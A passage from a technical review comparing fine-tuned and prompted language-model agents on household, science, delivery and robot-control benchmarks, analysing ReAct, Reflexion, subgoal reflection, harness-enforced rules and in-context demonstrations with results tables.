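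The quadratic bound applies to costs that add up at every step, such as wasted time. A success rate counts each episode only once, so imitation can lower it by at most the chance that the agent makes any mistake during the episode. With a 1% error rate per step, that chance is 18% over 20 steps and 33% over 40. The bound is also a worst case, and many mistakes in a household game, such as going to the wrong cabinet, are easy to undo.

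Results from Du and colleagues fit the argument. They describe a kind of RL that starts each practice episode partway along a successful recording, close to the goal, and moves the start back as the model improves. They point out that this limits practice to starting points on the recorded path. Their method adds a later stage in which the model practises from states it reached by itself. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it scored 90.1%, against 83.0% for an earlier method that stays on the recorded path. But the new method also assigns credit differently, so the wider practice may explain only part of the 7-point difference.

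Imitation can still work well when the recordings are plentiful and well annotated. In *World-aware Planning Narratives Enhance Large Vision-Language Model Planner*, Shi, Fei and colleagues (2025) used SFT alone, with no practice in the simulator. They took 16,145 recorded ALFRED episodes and used a 72-billion-parameter model to reword the instructions, for example by describing objects by their appearance or use, and to write out reasoning for every action. This gave 80,875 training pairs.

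On EB-ALFRED, training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 2% to 62.7% and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 from 6% to 61.0%. When the training data added reasoning but did not reword the instructions, the two models reached only 47.0% and 46.0%.

The harness in this study gave the agent only images and the instruction, with no message about whether an action had worked. Shi and colleagues ran two prompted commercial models under the same restriction. GPT-4o scored 26%, compared with 56.3% in the usual harness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57.3%, compared with 64.0%. The trained Qwen model was 37 points ahead of GPT-4o in the harness Qwen was trained for, but only 6 points ahead of GPT-4o's score in the usual harness. Much of a specialist's lead can come from testing in a harness that suits its training.

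### ERA: recordings first, practice second

ERA uses SFT followed by RL. Chen and colleagues started from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 0% on both EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation when prompted.

The first stage adds text and exercises to the expert recordings. For each recorded action in EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o wrote a description of the scene, a reflection on past steps and a plan. For EB-Manipulation, a program wrote the scene descriptions from the simulator's data because GPT-4o's were often wrong. The model also did exercises about the environment, such as filling in a missing action, reordering shuffled actions or giving an object's coordinates.

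For the RL stage, the researchers used tasks from three of the benchmark's groups and held out two others, which test common-sense references and descriptions of location. The table gives average success rates for each set.

| Training | EB-ALFRED, groups used in training (%) | EB-ALFRED, held-out groups (%) | EB-Manipulation, groups used in training (%) | EB-Manipulation, held-out groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
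| None, or RL alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on plain recordings | 59.3 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 7.3 |
| The same, then RL | 64.0 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 21.9 |
| SFT on annotated recordings and exercises | 62.0 | 47.0 | 45.1 | 32.3 |
| The same, then RL (full ERA) | 68.7 | 60.0 | 51.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 59.3 | 53.0 | 29.4 | 27.1 |

Across all five groups, the first stage, SFT, raised the model's score from 0% to 56.0% on EB-ALFRED and to 40.0% on EB-Manipulation. RL then added 9.2 and 8.3 points, respectively. Most of the final score therefore came from SFT, and RL improved the held-out groups more than the others.

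RL alone produced no improvement because the model never succeeded and so never earned the main reward. The small Qwen model on ALFWorld had a 4% success rate, so a batch of 128 practice attempts contained about five successes, which was enough to begin learning without recordings.

In the RL stage, adding rewards for subgoals and penalties for impossible actions raised the score on the held-out EB-ALFRED groups from 46% to 60%. Judging whole turns instead of single tokens raised it from 48% to 60%, which matches what Liang and colleagues found on ALFWorld.

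RL after SFT can make a model more specialised at the expense of its wider ability. Chen and colleagues also applied two earlier RL methods, RL4VLM and VAGEN, to the same fine-tuned model. On EB-ALFRED, both raised scores on the groups used in training by 3 or 4 points, but scores on the held-out groups fell from 47% to 30% and 33%.

ERA's lead over GPT-4o on EB-ALFRED is 8.4 points overall and 7 points on the two held-out groups. The held-out groups contain only 100 tasks, so that 7-point lead could easily be chance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2 points higher than ERA on them. ERA's lead over GPT-4o on EB-Manipulation is less likely to be chance, at nearly 17 points on the held-out groups. ERA is therefore stronger evidence that training helps a small model control a robot arm than that training helps it plan household tasks better than a commercial model.

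### Earlier fine-tuning experiments

Before RL became common for these agents, the main question was whether fine-tuning helped at all. *LOTA-BENCH* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested many language models as planners on ALFRED tasks, with six worked examples in the prompt. It included pairs of models in which the developer had tuned one version on general instructions or chat, and the tuned versions did no better than the originals. The training that improved results in the later experiments used the tasks themselves or data from the same simulator. Scores were also much lower then, with GPT-3 at 21% on these tasks and GPT-4 at 40% in a modified set-up.

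*ET-Plan-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared prompted GPT-4 with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on questions and answers about simulated homes. On basic tasks of finding an object and moving it, LLaMA scored 74.3% and GPT-4 scored 73.8%. Across 17 kinds of task, the difference never exceeded 4 points. This was early evidence that a small model could catch up with a much larger one, but the comparison has no score for LLaMA without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much the fine-tuning helped.

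### How far the results reach

All the large gains come from small models that started near zero. A model that solves 4% of tasks still has to learn basics of the game, such as which commands exist and how to avoid loops. A stronger model already knows much of this, so the same training should add less. The 83-point gain came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it would be a mistake to expect it elsewhere.

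The practice also took little time and computing power. Feng and colleagues ran 128 attempts in each of 150 rounds, or 19,200 attempts per model. At about six minutes per round, training the smaller model takes roughly 15 hours on two graphics processors. If each attempt took a physical robot five minutes, the same practice would take more than two months without a break.

Unlike a real kitchen, a simulator can also reset eight copies of a room to exactly the same state, as GRPO and GiGPO require, and check every goal condition without error. Identical states are also easy to detect in a text game. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this would be harder in complex environments, where GiGPO would gradually turn back into GRPO.

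The test tasks also resemble the training tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained on about 3,500 ALFWorld tasks and tested on 140 others, all from the same six types. The test rooms may be new, but the tasks use procedures already practised in training, such as heating an egg.

In ERA, a model trained by SFT on plain recordings scored 27 points lower on the held-out EB-ALFRED groups than on the groups used in training. GPT-4o, which had trained on neither, scored only 6 points lower, so the held-out groups are not much harder. Most of the 27-point difference probably reflects how closely the test tasks matched the recordings. Better data and RL cut the difference to about 9 points.

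None of these experiments fine-tunes a model of frontier size. The largest model they train is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 in the work of Liang and colleagues. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, but only as a comparison for the trained models. Qwen3.5 scored 17.2% on WebShop, an online shopping game. Companies with the largest models may well have trained them on household simulators without publishing the results.

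ALFWorld would be a poor place to run the missing experiment because scores there are already close to the maximum. Ju and colleagues brought a 27-billion-parameter model to 93.3% with written instructions alone, so training might add almost nothing to a frontier model with a good prompt. Robot-arm control would be more informative, because ERA, the best model in its comparison on EB-Manipulation, still failed more than half the tasks.

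## Experiments that take ReAct and Reflexion apart

ReAct and Reflexion do not change a model's weights, so any effect they have comes from text in its input, such as worked examples, written thoughts or lessons from failed attempts. Researchers can remove or alter these pieces one at a time and measure how the success rate changes.

### Acting with and without written thoughts

Yao and colleagues deleted the thoughts from ReAct's worked examples, leaving only actions and observations. On ALFWorld, the best of six such prompts succeeded on 45% of tasks, against 71% for the best ReAct prompt. ReAct had a higher success rate in all six paired comparisons, by a relative margin of 33% to 90%. Without thoughts, the agent often failed to break the goal into steps or lost track of the state of the room.

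The ReAct paper also tested whether the content of the thoughts matters. In one version, the thoughts only restated the goal and the current step. They left out when a step was finished, which step came next and where an object might be. The best prompt of this kind reached 53%. So with PaLM in 2022, both the presence and the content of the thoughts made a difference.

Two groups repeated the basic comparison in 2026. Jung and Jung tested older models, and in *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-flash. Both groups also used ScienceWorld, a text game in which the agent does school science experiments, such as boiling a substance or measuring its temperature.

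| Model | ALFWorld, no thoughts (%) | ALFWorld, ReAct (%) | ScienceWorld, no thoughts (%) | ScienceWorld, ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0 | 45.5 | 20.9 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.4 | 29.9 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 79.9 | 85.1 | 16.7 | 5.0 |

On ALFWorld, thoughts added 1.5 to 5.2 points, which is at most seven of the 134 tasks and could easily be chance. The 26-point advantage from 2022 has mostly disappeared. One likely reason is that later models have had more training in following instructions and can pick up the procedure directly from the worked examples.

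Results on ScienceWorld are less consistent. With ReAct, GPT-4o mini nearly doubled its score over 211 episodes, while DeepSeek-V4-flash fell from 10 solved tasks to 3 out of 60. The two groups used different episodes and prompts, so we can't tell from the table whether the model or the set-up caused the opposite results.

### What Verma and colleagues changed in the examples

Verma and colleagues tried to find which part of a ReAct prompt is responsible for its performance. In April and May 2024 they tested two versions of GPT-3.5 on all 134 ALFWorld tasks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60 tasks, ten of each type. They edited only the worked examples, not the test tasks or the simulator.

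In one variation, they gathered all the thoughts in an example into a single block before the first action. In a placebo variation, they replaced each thought with a stock prompting phrase that carries no information about the task. They also inserted two invalid actions into the examples, along with the simulator's reply, "Nothing happens". In another variation, they replaced the names of 36 objects and places in the examples with synonyms, so that "microwave" became "oven" while the test room still had a microwave. They also tried examples from a different task type.

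| Change to the worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-3.5 Instruct (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts moved to the front | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Two failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
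| One of two examples from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the front raised the scores of all three GPT models by 17 to 20 points and lowered Claude's by about 7 points, or four tasks. At least for these models, alternating thoughts with actions was not the reason the prompt worked.

The placebo result only partly supports Verma and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. The GPT models fit that conclusion, but Claude's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30.0%, a drop too large to put down to chance even with 60 tasks. Claude was also the only one of the four models to solve more than half the tasks with the standard prompt. Every variation kept some kind of thoughts, so the experiment can't show how the models would have done without any.

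The change in the last row has the largest effect. When both examples came from another task type, GPT-4 went from 14 solved tasks to none, and Claude from 34 to 4. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models imitate a similar solved problem rather than reason about the new one.

Missing vocabulary could explain part of the collapse, but not all of it. The standard ReAct prompt doesn't list the permitted commands, so a model learns their wording from the examples. For heating tasks, the swapped examples showed only how to move an object, so the model never saw the command for heating. But when GPT-3.5 Instruct had examples of placing one object and had to place two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, although the examples contained every command it needed. With examples of heating an object and then placing it, success at simply placing one fell from 18% to 0%.

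In the synonym test, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost stopped solving tasks, while GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude changed by less than 7 points. A model would fail this way if it copied "cupboard 1" from an example into a room that has a "cabinet 1", because it would get an error every time.

Mismatched examples also have a fairly simple remedy, which is to include one example for each of the six task types in the prompt. With this prompt, GPT-4 scored 23.3% and Claude 50.0%, close to their standard results. The matching example came last, the position that worked best in a trial with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

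These results come from 60 tasks, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, and their baseline scores were low. GPT-4 scored 23.3%, far below PaLM's score in 2022. Many failures seem to have been formatting errors. After GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a thought, its next command was invalid 80% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku produced no valid commands. Current harnesses often list the permitted commands, which removes much of that problem. The 2026 comparisons on ALFWorld also show that thoughts add little there, but none of the 2026 experiments in this section repeats the example swap, so they don't show how badly a current model would do with the wrong examples.

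### How much of Reflexion is just trying again

Shinn and colleagues reported that a ReAct agent with Reflexion solved 130 of ALFWorld's 134 tasks, or 97%, within twelve trials. To interpret that result, we need to know how many tasks the agent would solve in twelve trials without any lessons from earlier attempts.

If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

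1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent with a 50% success rate reaches 75% with two independent tries. With twelve tries, an agent with a 25% success rate would reach about 97%, the same as Reflexion.

Real agents gain much less from retrying, because their tries are not independent. An agent that first looks for soap in the cabinets is likely to look there again. Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two tries raise its success rate to 99% on the easy half and 19% on the hard half, so its average rises only from 50% to 59%. The formula, applied to an average success rate, therefore gives an upper limit for plain retrying.

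Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, measured how far agents fall below that ceiling. They gave ReAct agents one trial and then five on the same 134 ALFWorld tasks, with at most 30 steps per trial.

| Model, with ReAct | One trial (%) | Five trials (%) | Five independent trials, by the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 20.1 | 24.6 | 67 |
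| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 14.9 | 24.6 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.8 | 48.5 | 91 |

GPT-5.4 mini solved 52 tasks in one trial and 65 within five. With four more tries, it solved only about 13 of the 82 tasks it had failed at first. This leaves a lot of room for methods that get an agent to act differently on its next attempt.

In the original Reflexion experiment, Shinn and colleagues also ran a ReAct agent that got the same number of trials but wrote no lessons. It stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished at roughly 75%, about 22 points behind Reflexion. This is the best evidence that the lessons themselves help, although it comes from a single benchmark and 2023 models.

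The *MetaAct* experiments include a newer Reflexion run that allowed up to three tries per task. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 114 of 134 tasks with ReAct and 128 with Reflexion. If Reflexion's first tries went as well as the ReAct run, up to two more tries solved 14 of the 20 tasks that had failed. That is a far higher rate than GPT-5.4 mini's 13 of 82, but the models and harnesses differ, and Zhao and colleagues list no agent that retries without lessons.

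ScienceWorld is the only one of their four benchmarks where Reflexion beat the ceiling for independent retries. ReAct solved 5% of the tasks, so three independent tries would solve about 14%, and Reflexion solved 21.7%. On WebShop, the online shopping game, Reflexion solved 21%, well under the 32% ceiling. Shinn and colleagues had also found no real improvement on WebShop and stopped after four trials. They thought the task needed varied exploration, such as trying quite different search terms, which the lessons did not encourage.

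Lu and colleagues also tested stored lessons directly. Their own agent uses a model to predict the outcomes of several candidate actions before it picks one, and it writes short notes after each step. With Gemma 4 on ALFWorld, the agent scored 56.7% in one trial and 80.6% in five without any notes. Notes on which actions had worked or failed lowered those scores to 49.3% and 73.9%, while notes on how the environment responds raised them to 68.7% and 88.8%. On ScienceWorld the pattern reversed, and notes about actions helped instead.

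The extra value of lessons comes down to a simple product:

gain = (1 − *p*) × (*q*₁ − *q*₀),

where *p* is the share of tasks solved at the first try, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the shares of the remaining tasks that later tries solve with and without lessons. An agent that already solves 85% of tasks can gain at most 15 points, however good its lessons are. Lessons that describe the wrong cause can make *q*₁ smaller than *q*₀.

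### Combining the parts in one harness

For *AgentSpec*, Chen and colleagues built a harness that lets researchers swap the reasoning, memory and reflection components separately. Their main test was DeliveryBench, the simulated delivery job. The table shows average hourly profits in dollars, with the same basic memory throughout. Two of the models, both from the Qwen3.5 family, can run with or without built-in reasoning, which is text a model writes to itself before answering.

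| Model | No added reasoning prompt | ReAct | ReAct with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.54 | 30.39 | 40.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.73 | 31.53 | 32.93 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion, built-in reasoning on | 13.83 | 26.97 | 33.58 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion, built-in reasoning off | 8.27 | 9.49 | 27.88 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, built-in reasoning on | 7.13 | 12.64 | 14.69 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, built-in reasoning off | −4.12 | 10.30 | 14.68 |

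ReAct raised profit in all six rows, and Reflexion raised it further in all six. This consistency is more convincing than any single figure, because results probably vary a lot between runs. For example, with built-in reasoning off, the biggest Qwen model earned 9.49 with ReAct but 22.98 with plain chain-of-thought prompting, which also asks for reasoning before each action. With built-in reasoning on, it earned 26.97 with ReAct and 20.70 with chain-of-thought. This experiment also has no agent that retries without lessons, so some of Reflexion's gain could come from repeated attempts.

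The table leaves out GPT-5 mini because the paper lists identical profits for it and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. One set must be a copying error, and the GPT-5 mini figures are probably wrong because the Qwen figures appear again elsewhere in the paper.

Reflection needs a model that can diagnose its own mistakes. Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters lost $9.91 an hour with ReAct and $20.06 an hour with Reflexion added. On ten small grid-world puzzles, where the agent finds its way past walls and lava, GPT-5 mini solved four with ReAct and one with Reflexion. Ten puzzles are too few to show that Reflexion hurts, but there is no sign here that it helps.

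One logged episode shows reflection working as intended. The harness used Self-Refine, in which a model criticises each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The agent had picked up food for two orders but kept failing to put it in the delivery bag because its command was malformed. After more failures, the model's feedback was to look inside the bag before trying again. The agent did so, split the command into two simpler ones, and packed both orders. The simulator had returned an explicit error, and the agent could easily find out what was wrong. With Gemini 3 Flash, however, Self-Refine cut ReAct's profit by about half, from 31.53 to 15.87.

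### Checking progress at every step

In Reflexion, the model reflects only after an attempt has failed. ReflAct, which Jeonghye Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, moves reflection into the attempt itself. Before each action, the model writes down its current state in relation to the goal, where a ReAct thought would usually plan the next move. SGG-ReflAct, by Jung and Jung, adds a plan of four subgoals at the start. At every step, the model names its current subgoal and compares its state with that subgoal, which gives more guidance early on, when the final goal is still far away.

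The ALFWorld gains were largest for weaker models. Llama 3.1 scored 29.9% with ReAct, 35.8% with ReflAct and 50.7% with SGG-ReflAct. GPT-4o mini scored 45.5%, 62.7% and 72.4%, respectively. For GPT-4o, ReflAct accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the subgoals led to one more completed task.

Jung and Jung then tested the plan separately from the reflection by running Llama on ScienceWorld with the subgoal plan in its prompt but the old instruction to reflect on the final goal. Success rose only from 25.6% to 27.5%. It reached 33.6% when they told the model to reflect on the current subgoal instead, which made it use the plan at every step.

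The reason seems to be that mistakes accumulate more slowly with SGG-ReflAct. With ReflAct, the simulator rejected 14.5% of Llama's commands in the first third of an episode and 71.4% in the last third. With SGG-ReflAct, it rejected 49.7% in the last third. The effect did not carry over fully to GPT-4o mini, whose overall rejection rate stayed at about 33%.

Subgoals helped most on tasks with a strict order of steps. On boiling tasks, they raised Llama's success rate from 0% with ReflAct to 55.6%, though such categories contain few episodes. On questions about which animal lives longest, which need only two actions, the four-step plan lowered success from 66.7% to 53.3%. Plan quality also mattered. For melting, the planner sometimes wrote "change its state to liquid", which repeats the task and leaves out the heat source. Searching through more candidate plans didn't fix this and gave lower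 success rates than the single plan in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Instructing the planner to include the required operations raised GPT-4o's success on tasks of this kind by up to 16.7 points.

The evidence for ReflAct is mixed. Zhao and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V4-flash on the same 134 ALFWorld tasks and got 71.6%, 13 points below their ReAct agent and 8 below the agent that wrote no thoughts. Jung and Jung were testing their own method, while Zhao and colleagues were testing a competing one. ReflAct may still be useful, but its 17-point gain with GPT-4o mini can't be assumed to transfer to a new model without a test.

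### Rules in the prompt and rules in the harness

A correct lesson can fail to change what the agent does. ScienceWorld has a "focus" command, which declares the object that the experiment is about. In temperature tasks, the agent must focus on the thermometer first, and focusing on the other object too early can end the episode at once. When Zhao and colleagues put rules like this one into the prompt, the agent broke them in 70% of episodes, the same share as without the rules. On WebShop, 39% of episodes had violations with the rules in the prompt and 40% without.

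*MetaAct* enforces the rules outside the model. A language model compares failed and successful logs from training tasks and fills in a rule template, such as "do A before B" or "do not return to a place already searched". A program turns the rule into a filter on the agent's actions and replays the old logs to see what the filter would have blocked. It accepts a rule only if the filter would have stopped at least 30% of the failed runs and blocked few useful actions. The successful logs are essential. A WebShop rule derived from failures alone would have wrongly blocked actions in 61% of the successful runs.

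With the filter, the share of ScienceWorld episodes with violations fell from 70% to zero, and the average score, which gives partial credit, rose from 44.5 to 54.6. Putting the same rules in the prompt did not change the score. In a separate run with GPT-4.1 mini, the largest gain came from blocking an action that broke the rules and telling the model why.

In a side test on 60 ScienceWorld tasks, ReAct and ReflAct each solved 3 tasks (5%), an agent with hand-written constraints solved 18 (30%), and one with automatically written constraints solved 22 (36.7%). The low ReAct and ReflAct scores make the constraints look more effective than they are. In the main comparison, ReflAct solved 13.3% and the agent without thoughts solved 16.7%, so 10 tasks is a fairer baseline. The agent with hand-written constraints also used about three times as many tokens per episode as ReAct.

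Constraints can only prevent mistakes that fit one of the templates, and here they came from logs of training tasks. They are therefore another way to give a prompted agent task knowledge, in a form the model cannot ignore.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models already reason before each answer, so ReAct's written thoughts may now be redundant. If so, ReAct should help less when built-in reasoning is on. In the DeliveryBench table, this holds for only one of the two Qwen models. For the 9-billion-parameter model, ReAct added about 14 dollars an hour with built-in reasoning off and 5.5 with it on. For the 397-billion-parameter model, it added about 1 dollar an hour with built-in reasoning off and 13 with it on.

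The token counts suggest that ReAct changes how a reasoning model works, and doesn't just add text. With built-in reasoning on, the larger Qwen model wrote about 2,040 tokens per step without ReAct and 1,170 with it. GPT-5 also wrote less with ReAct, and both models earned more with it.

Part of the answer may be that a ReAct thought such as "I have checked cabinets 1 to 4" normally stays in the input for the rest of the episode. Built-in reasoning can plan the next step just as well, but some harnesses discard it once the model has acted. A separate thought adds less when the harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning or a good record of the agent's progress. None of these experiments varied only what the harness keeps, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

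Reasoning can be a poor substitute for experience. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated physics puzzles where success depends on exact positions and forces. On the two hardest levels, its success rate rose from near zero to 100% and 76% once the agent could experiment and carry written lessons between episodes. The model presumably knew the laws of physics well enough, but it could learn how this simulator behaves only by trying things.

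### When each strategy pays

Written thoughts are useful when a task has several dependent steps and the model would otherwise act without planning or forget what it has done. On ALFWorld, they raise the success rate by a few points at best when a recent model is given worked examples of the right task type. Designers should pay more attention to the examples than to the thoughts. If they can't know the task type in advance, they should include an example of each type, or at least list the permitted commands.

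They also don't help a model that has already been trained on the task. Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DeliveryBench with GRPO, an RL method. Before training, ReAct raised the model's hourly profit from −3.07 to 0.00. After training, the model earned 5.80 per hour without ReAct and 5.62 with it. Training had taught the model to act on one input format, and switching to ReAct's format added nothing useful.

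Reflexion suits tasks where the agent can safely retry from the same starting point, reliably tell when it has failed, and state the cause in a sentence. A text game meets all of these conditions. A robot that has dropped a glass cannot retry from the same starting point, and a lesson about where the soap was helps only if the soap is there again. Reflexion also adds little if the first try almost always succeeds, or if the model is too weak to work out what went wrong. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an 8-billion-parameter model to notice and repair its own errors within an episode, so far only for software tools.

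Checking progress against a subgoal at every step is most promising for smaller models on long tasks whose steps have a fixed order, if the plan names the actual operations. When one wrong action can end the episode and the rule against it is known, enforcing that rule in the harness is safer than writing it in the prompt.

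## Experiments that put demonstrations and past experience in the prompt

A specialist has usually practiced far more on a benchmark than a prompted agent has, so a fairer comparison would give the prompted agent the same experience. Some models now accept a million or more tokens of input, enough to fit hundreds of recorded episodes in a single prompt.

### Hundreds of expert episodes in one prompt

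In *LMAct* (2025), Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models between 0 and 512 complete expert episodes, up to a limit of one million tokens, and then had them attempt the same task from a new starting state. The six tasks were tic-tac-toe, chess, small crosswords, finding a target in a grid world, the Atari game Phoenix and making a simulated cheetah run. The prompts did not explain the rules, so a model had to work out what to do from the episodes and its general knowledge. Each score is an average over 100 test episodes.

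The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, OpenAI's early reasoning models (o1-mini, o1-preview and o1), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Gemini models. The researchers varied the number of episodes for all of them except Claude, whose usage limits were too low. In most cases the extra episodes made little difference.

| Task | Best result | Effect of more expert episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Close to the expert | Gemini models improved steadily when the prompt gave positions as coordinates; most models got worse when it drew the grid in text |
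| Tic-tac-toe | Equal to the expert | o1-mini and o1-preview improved up to 256 episodes |
| Crosswords | Nearly all solved, by o1-preview and o1 | Little; o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse |
| Cheetah | About half the expert's score | One or two episodes helped; more hurt |
| Chess | Mostly losses to a very weak program | None |
| Phoenix | Below random play | The first episode helped slightly; more did not |

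On Phoenix, the best model in a trial with one demonstration scored 42.8 points, while the demonstrations averaged 459.9. The models tended to repeat their last action, but holding down the fire button in this game releases only one shot.

The flat results could mean that the models failed to find the relevant part of a long prompt, so Ruoss and colleagues ran a control. They put a single episode in the prompt and replayed it, so that the model only had to find its place and copy the recorded action. All the models except o1-mini generally did this well, so they could evidently read the format. But copying from one episode is much easier than finding useful moves among 512, so the models may still have failed to find the relevant parts of the longest prompts.

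The cases where extra episodes hurt performance are harder to explain. On the cheetah task and the grid drawn as text, the models chose worse actions but did not produce more illegal ones. Ruoss and colleagues call this in-context interference and do not determine its cause.

LMAct has no fine-tuned model, so it compares prompted models with an expert, not with a trained specialist. Ruoss and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that mostly show the agent everything it needs to know, unlike a kitchen with closed cabinets. They did so because an expert who knows where the soap is will walk straight to it, and a model that copies the expert learns to act as if it knew the location too.

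### One recording against fifty

The closest published experiment to a fair test is in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026). Guo, Mo and colleagues put one of the recordings used to train a set of robot policies in the prompt of a general-purpose VLM.

The experiments used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Most of the rival policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are vision-language models trained further to output robot actions. Each rival trained on 50 recordings per task, or 2,500 in all, made in tidy scenes, while the test scenes vary at random. The prompted model, with its weights unchanged, received one recording of the task, drawn at random from the same set.

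A training recording is a stream of continuous arm movements, which a language model can't easily use. Guo and colleagues convert it in four steps:

1. A program reduces the movement to a sequence of waypoints and gripper states.
2. The program turns the path to each waypoint into short commands, such as moving the left gripper a few centimetres along one axis.
3. It adds camera images, the robot's state and the measured effect of each command.
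4. A VLM reviews the episode and writes a short reason for each step.

The prompted model then controls the robot with the same commands and looks at new images after each batch.

| Agent | Recordings per task | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence | 50, in training | 46.0 |
| LingBot-VLA | 50, in training | 50.4 |
| HarnessVLA, a prompted agent that directs a trained VLA | 50, in training | 58.4 |
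| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 0 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 1, in the prompt | 62.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 0 | 53.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 1, in the prompt | 73.6 |

One recording raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 20 points and put it 23 points above the best policy that worked alone. Each score comes from 500 episodes, so chance would move a score by only about 4 points in either direction.

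Nearly all of the improvement came from the first recording. Gemini scored 62.2% with one recording, 63.6% with two, 65.4% with four and 62.7% with eight, and chance could explain those differences. LMAct found the same pattern, but this experiment used a much newer model and a more realistic task.

The model's strength mattered more than the recording. With the same help, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 14.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.2%, both below π0.5. Testing only those two models would have led to the conclusion that training works better than prompting.

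The prompted model and the trained policies use the same recordings and test tasks, but the prompted model also gets a grid drawn over its images, a memory of earlier steps, and a motion planner that carries out each command. Without the grid, Gemini's score with no recording fell from 47.0% to 32.4%, so the grid helped about as much as the recording did. The move from tidy to varied scenes also probably hurts the trained policies more, because they learned by imitation and the test scenes differ from those in their recordings. Nobody fine-tuned GPT-6 Astra on the 2,500 recordings, so we don't know whether it would have gained more from training on them than it did from having one in the prompt.

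Guo and colleagues found a similar lead on a second benchmark, RoboDojo. They excluded eight open-ended tasks for which the trained policies may have had no data. On the other 34, one recording raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 34.0% to 43.3%, while the best trained policy scored 19.3%. Raising the limit from 60 to 240 commands per episode increased the score of the agent with one recording from 31.2% to 47.2% on all 42 tasks.

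### Videos and recorded movements on real robots

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, tested GPT-6 Astra on physical robots through a system called GPT-Policy. They compared prompts containing no demonstration, selected frames from a video, and video frames plus the robot's recorded movements.

| Task | No demonstration | Video | Video and recorded movements |
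|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (a person) | not tested |
| Pick up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (a person) | not tested |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (a robot) | 3 of 3 |
| Remove and reinsert a plug | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (a robot) | 2 of 3 or 0 of 3 |

The last entry is uncertain because the results table in the paper gives two successes and the text gives none.

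With only three trials per condition, both successes on the towel task would fall on the video side one time in five even if the video made no difference. The four tasks together are more convincing, because GPT-6 Astra failed all 12 trials without a demonstration and succeeded in at least 7 of 12 with the fullest demonstration available.

The videos of people contain no robot movements, so the model has to work out what its gripper should do. It can learn the method from them, such as where to grip a towel and what to do first. Recorded robot movements fill in what happens between the frames. For the bottle cap task, the prompt had 13 video frames and 205 samples of the robot's movement. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this extra detail is why the robot's posture came closer to the demonstration. They did not test a trained policy on these tasks, so the experiment measures how much a demonstration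 helps, not the gap between prompted models and trained specialists.

A model can also learn to make better use of demonstrations. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple*, trained a robot policy to follow a video of the task. Each training scene allowed several tasks, so the policy could not guess from the scene alone which one to do. After training on 18,000 demonstrations, it succeeded in 66% of attempts at seven new simulated tasks, compared with 26% for a version trained without the video.

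LMAct's curves may be flat partly because general-purpose models of 2024 had probably had little practice at imitating long recordings of actions. Ruoss and colleagues thought that fine-tuning models to do this would be effective.

### Training episodes turned into written advice

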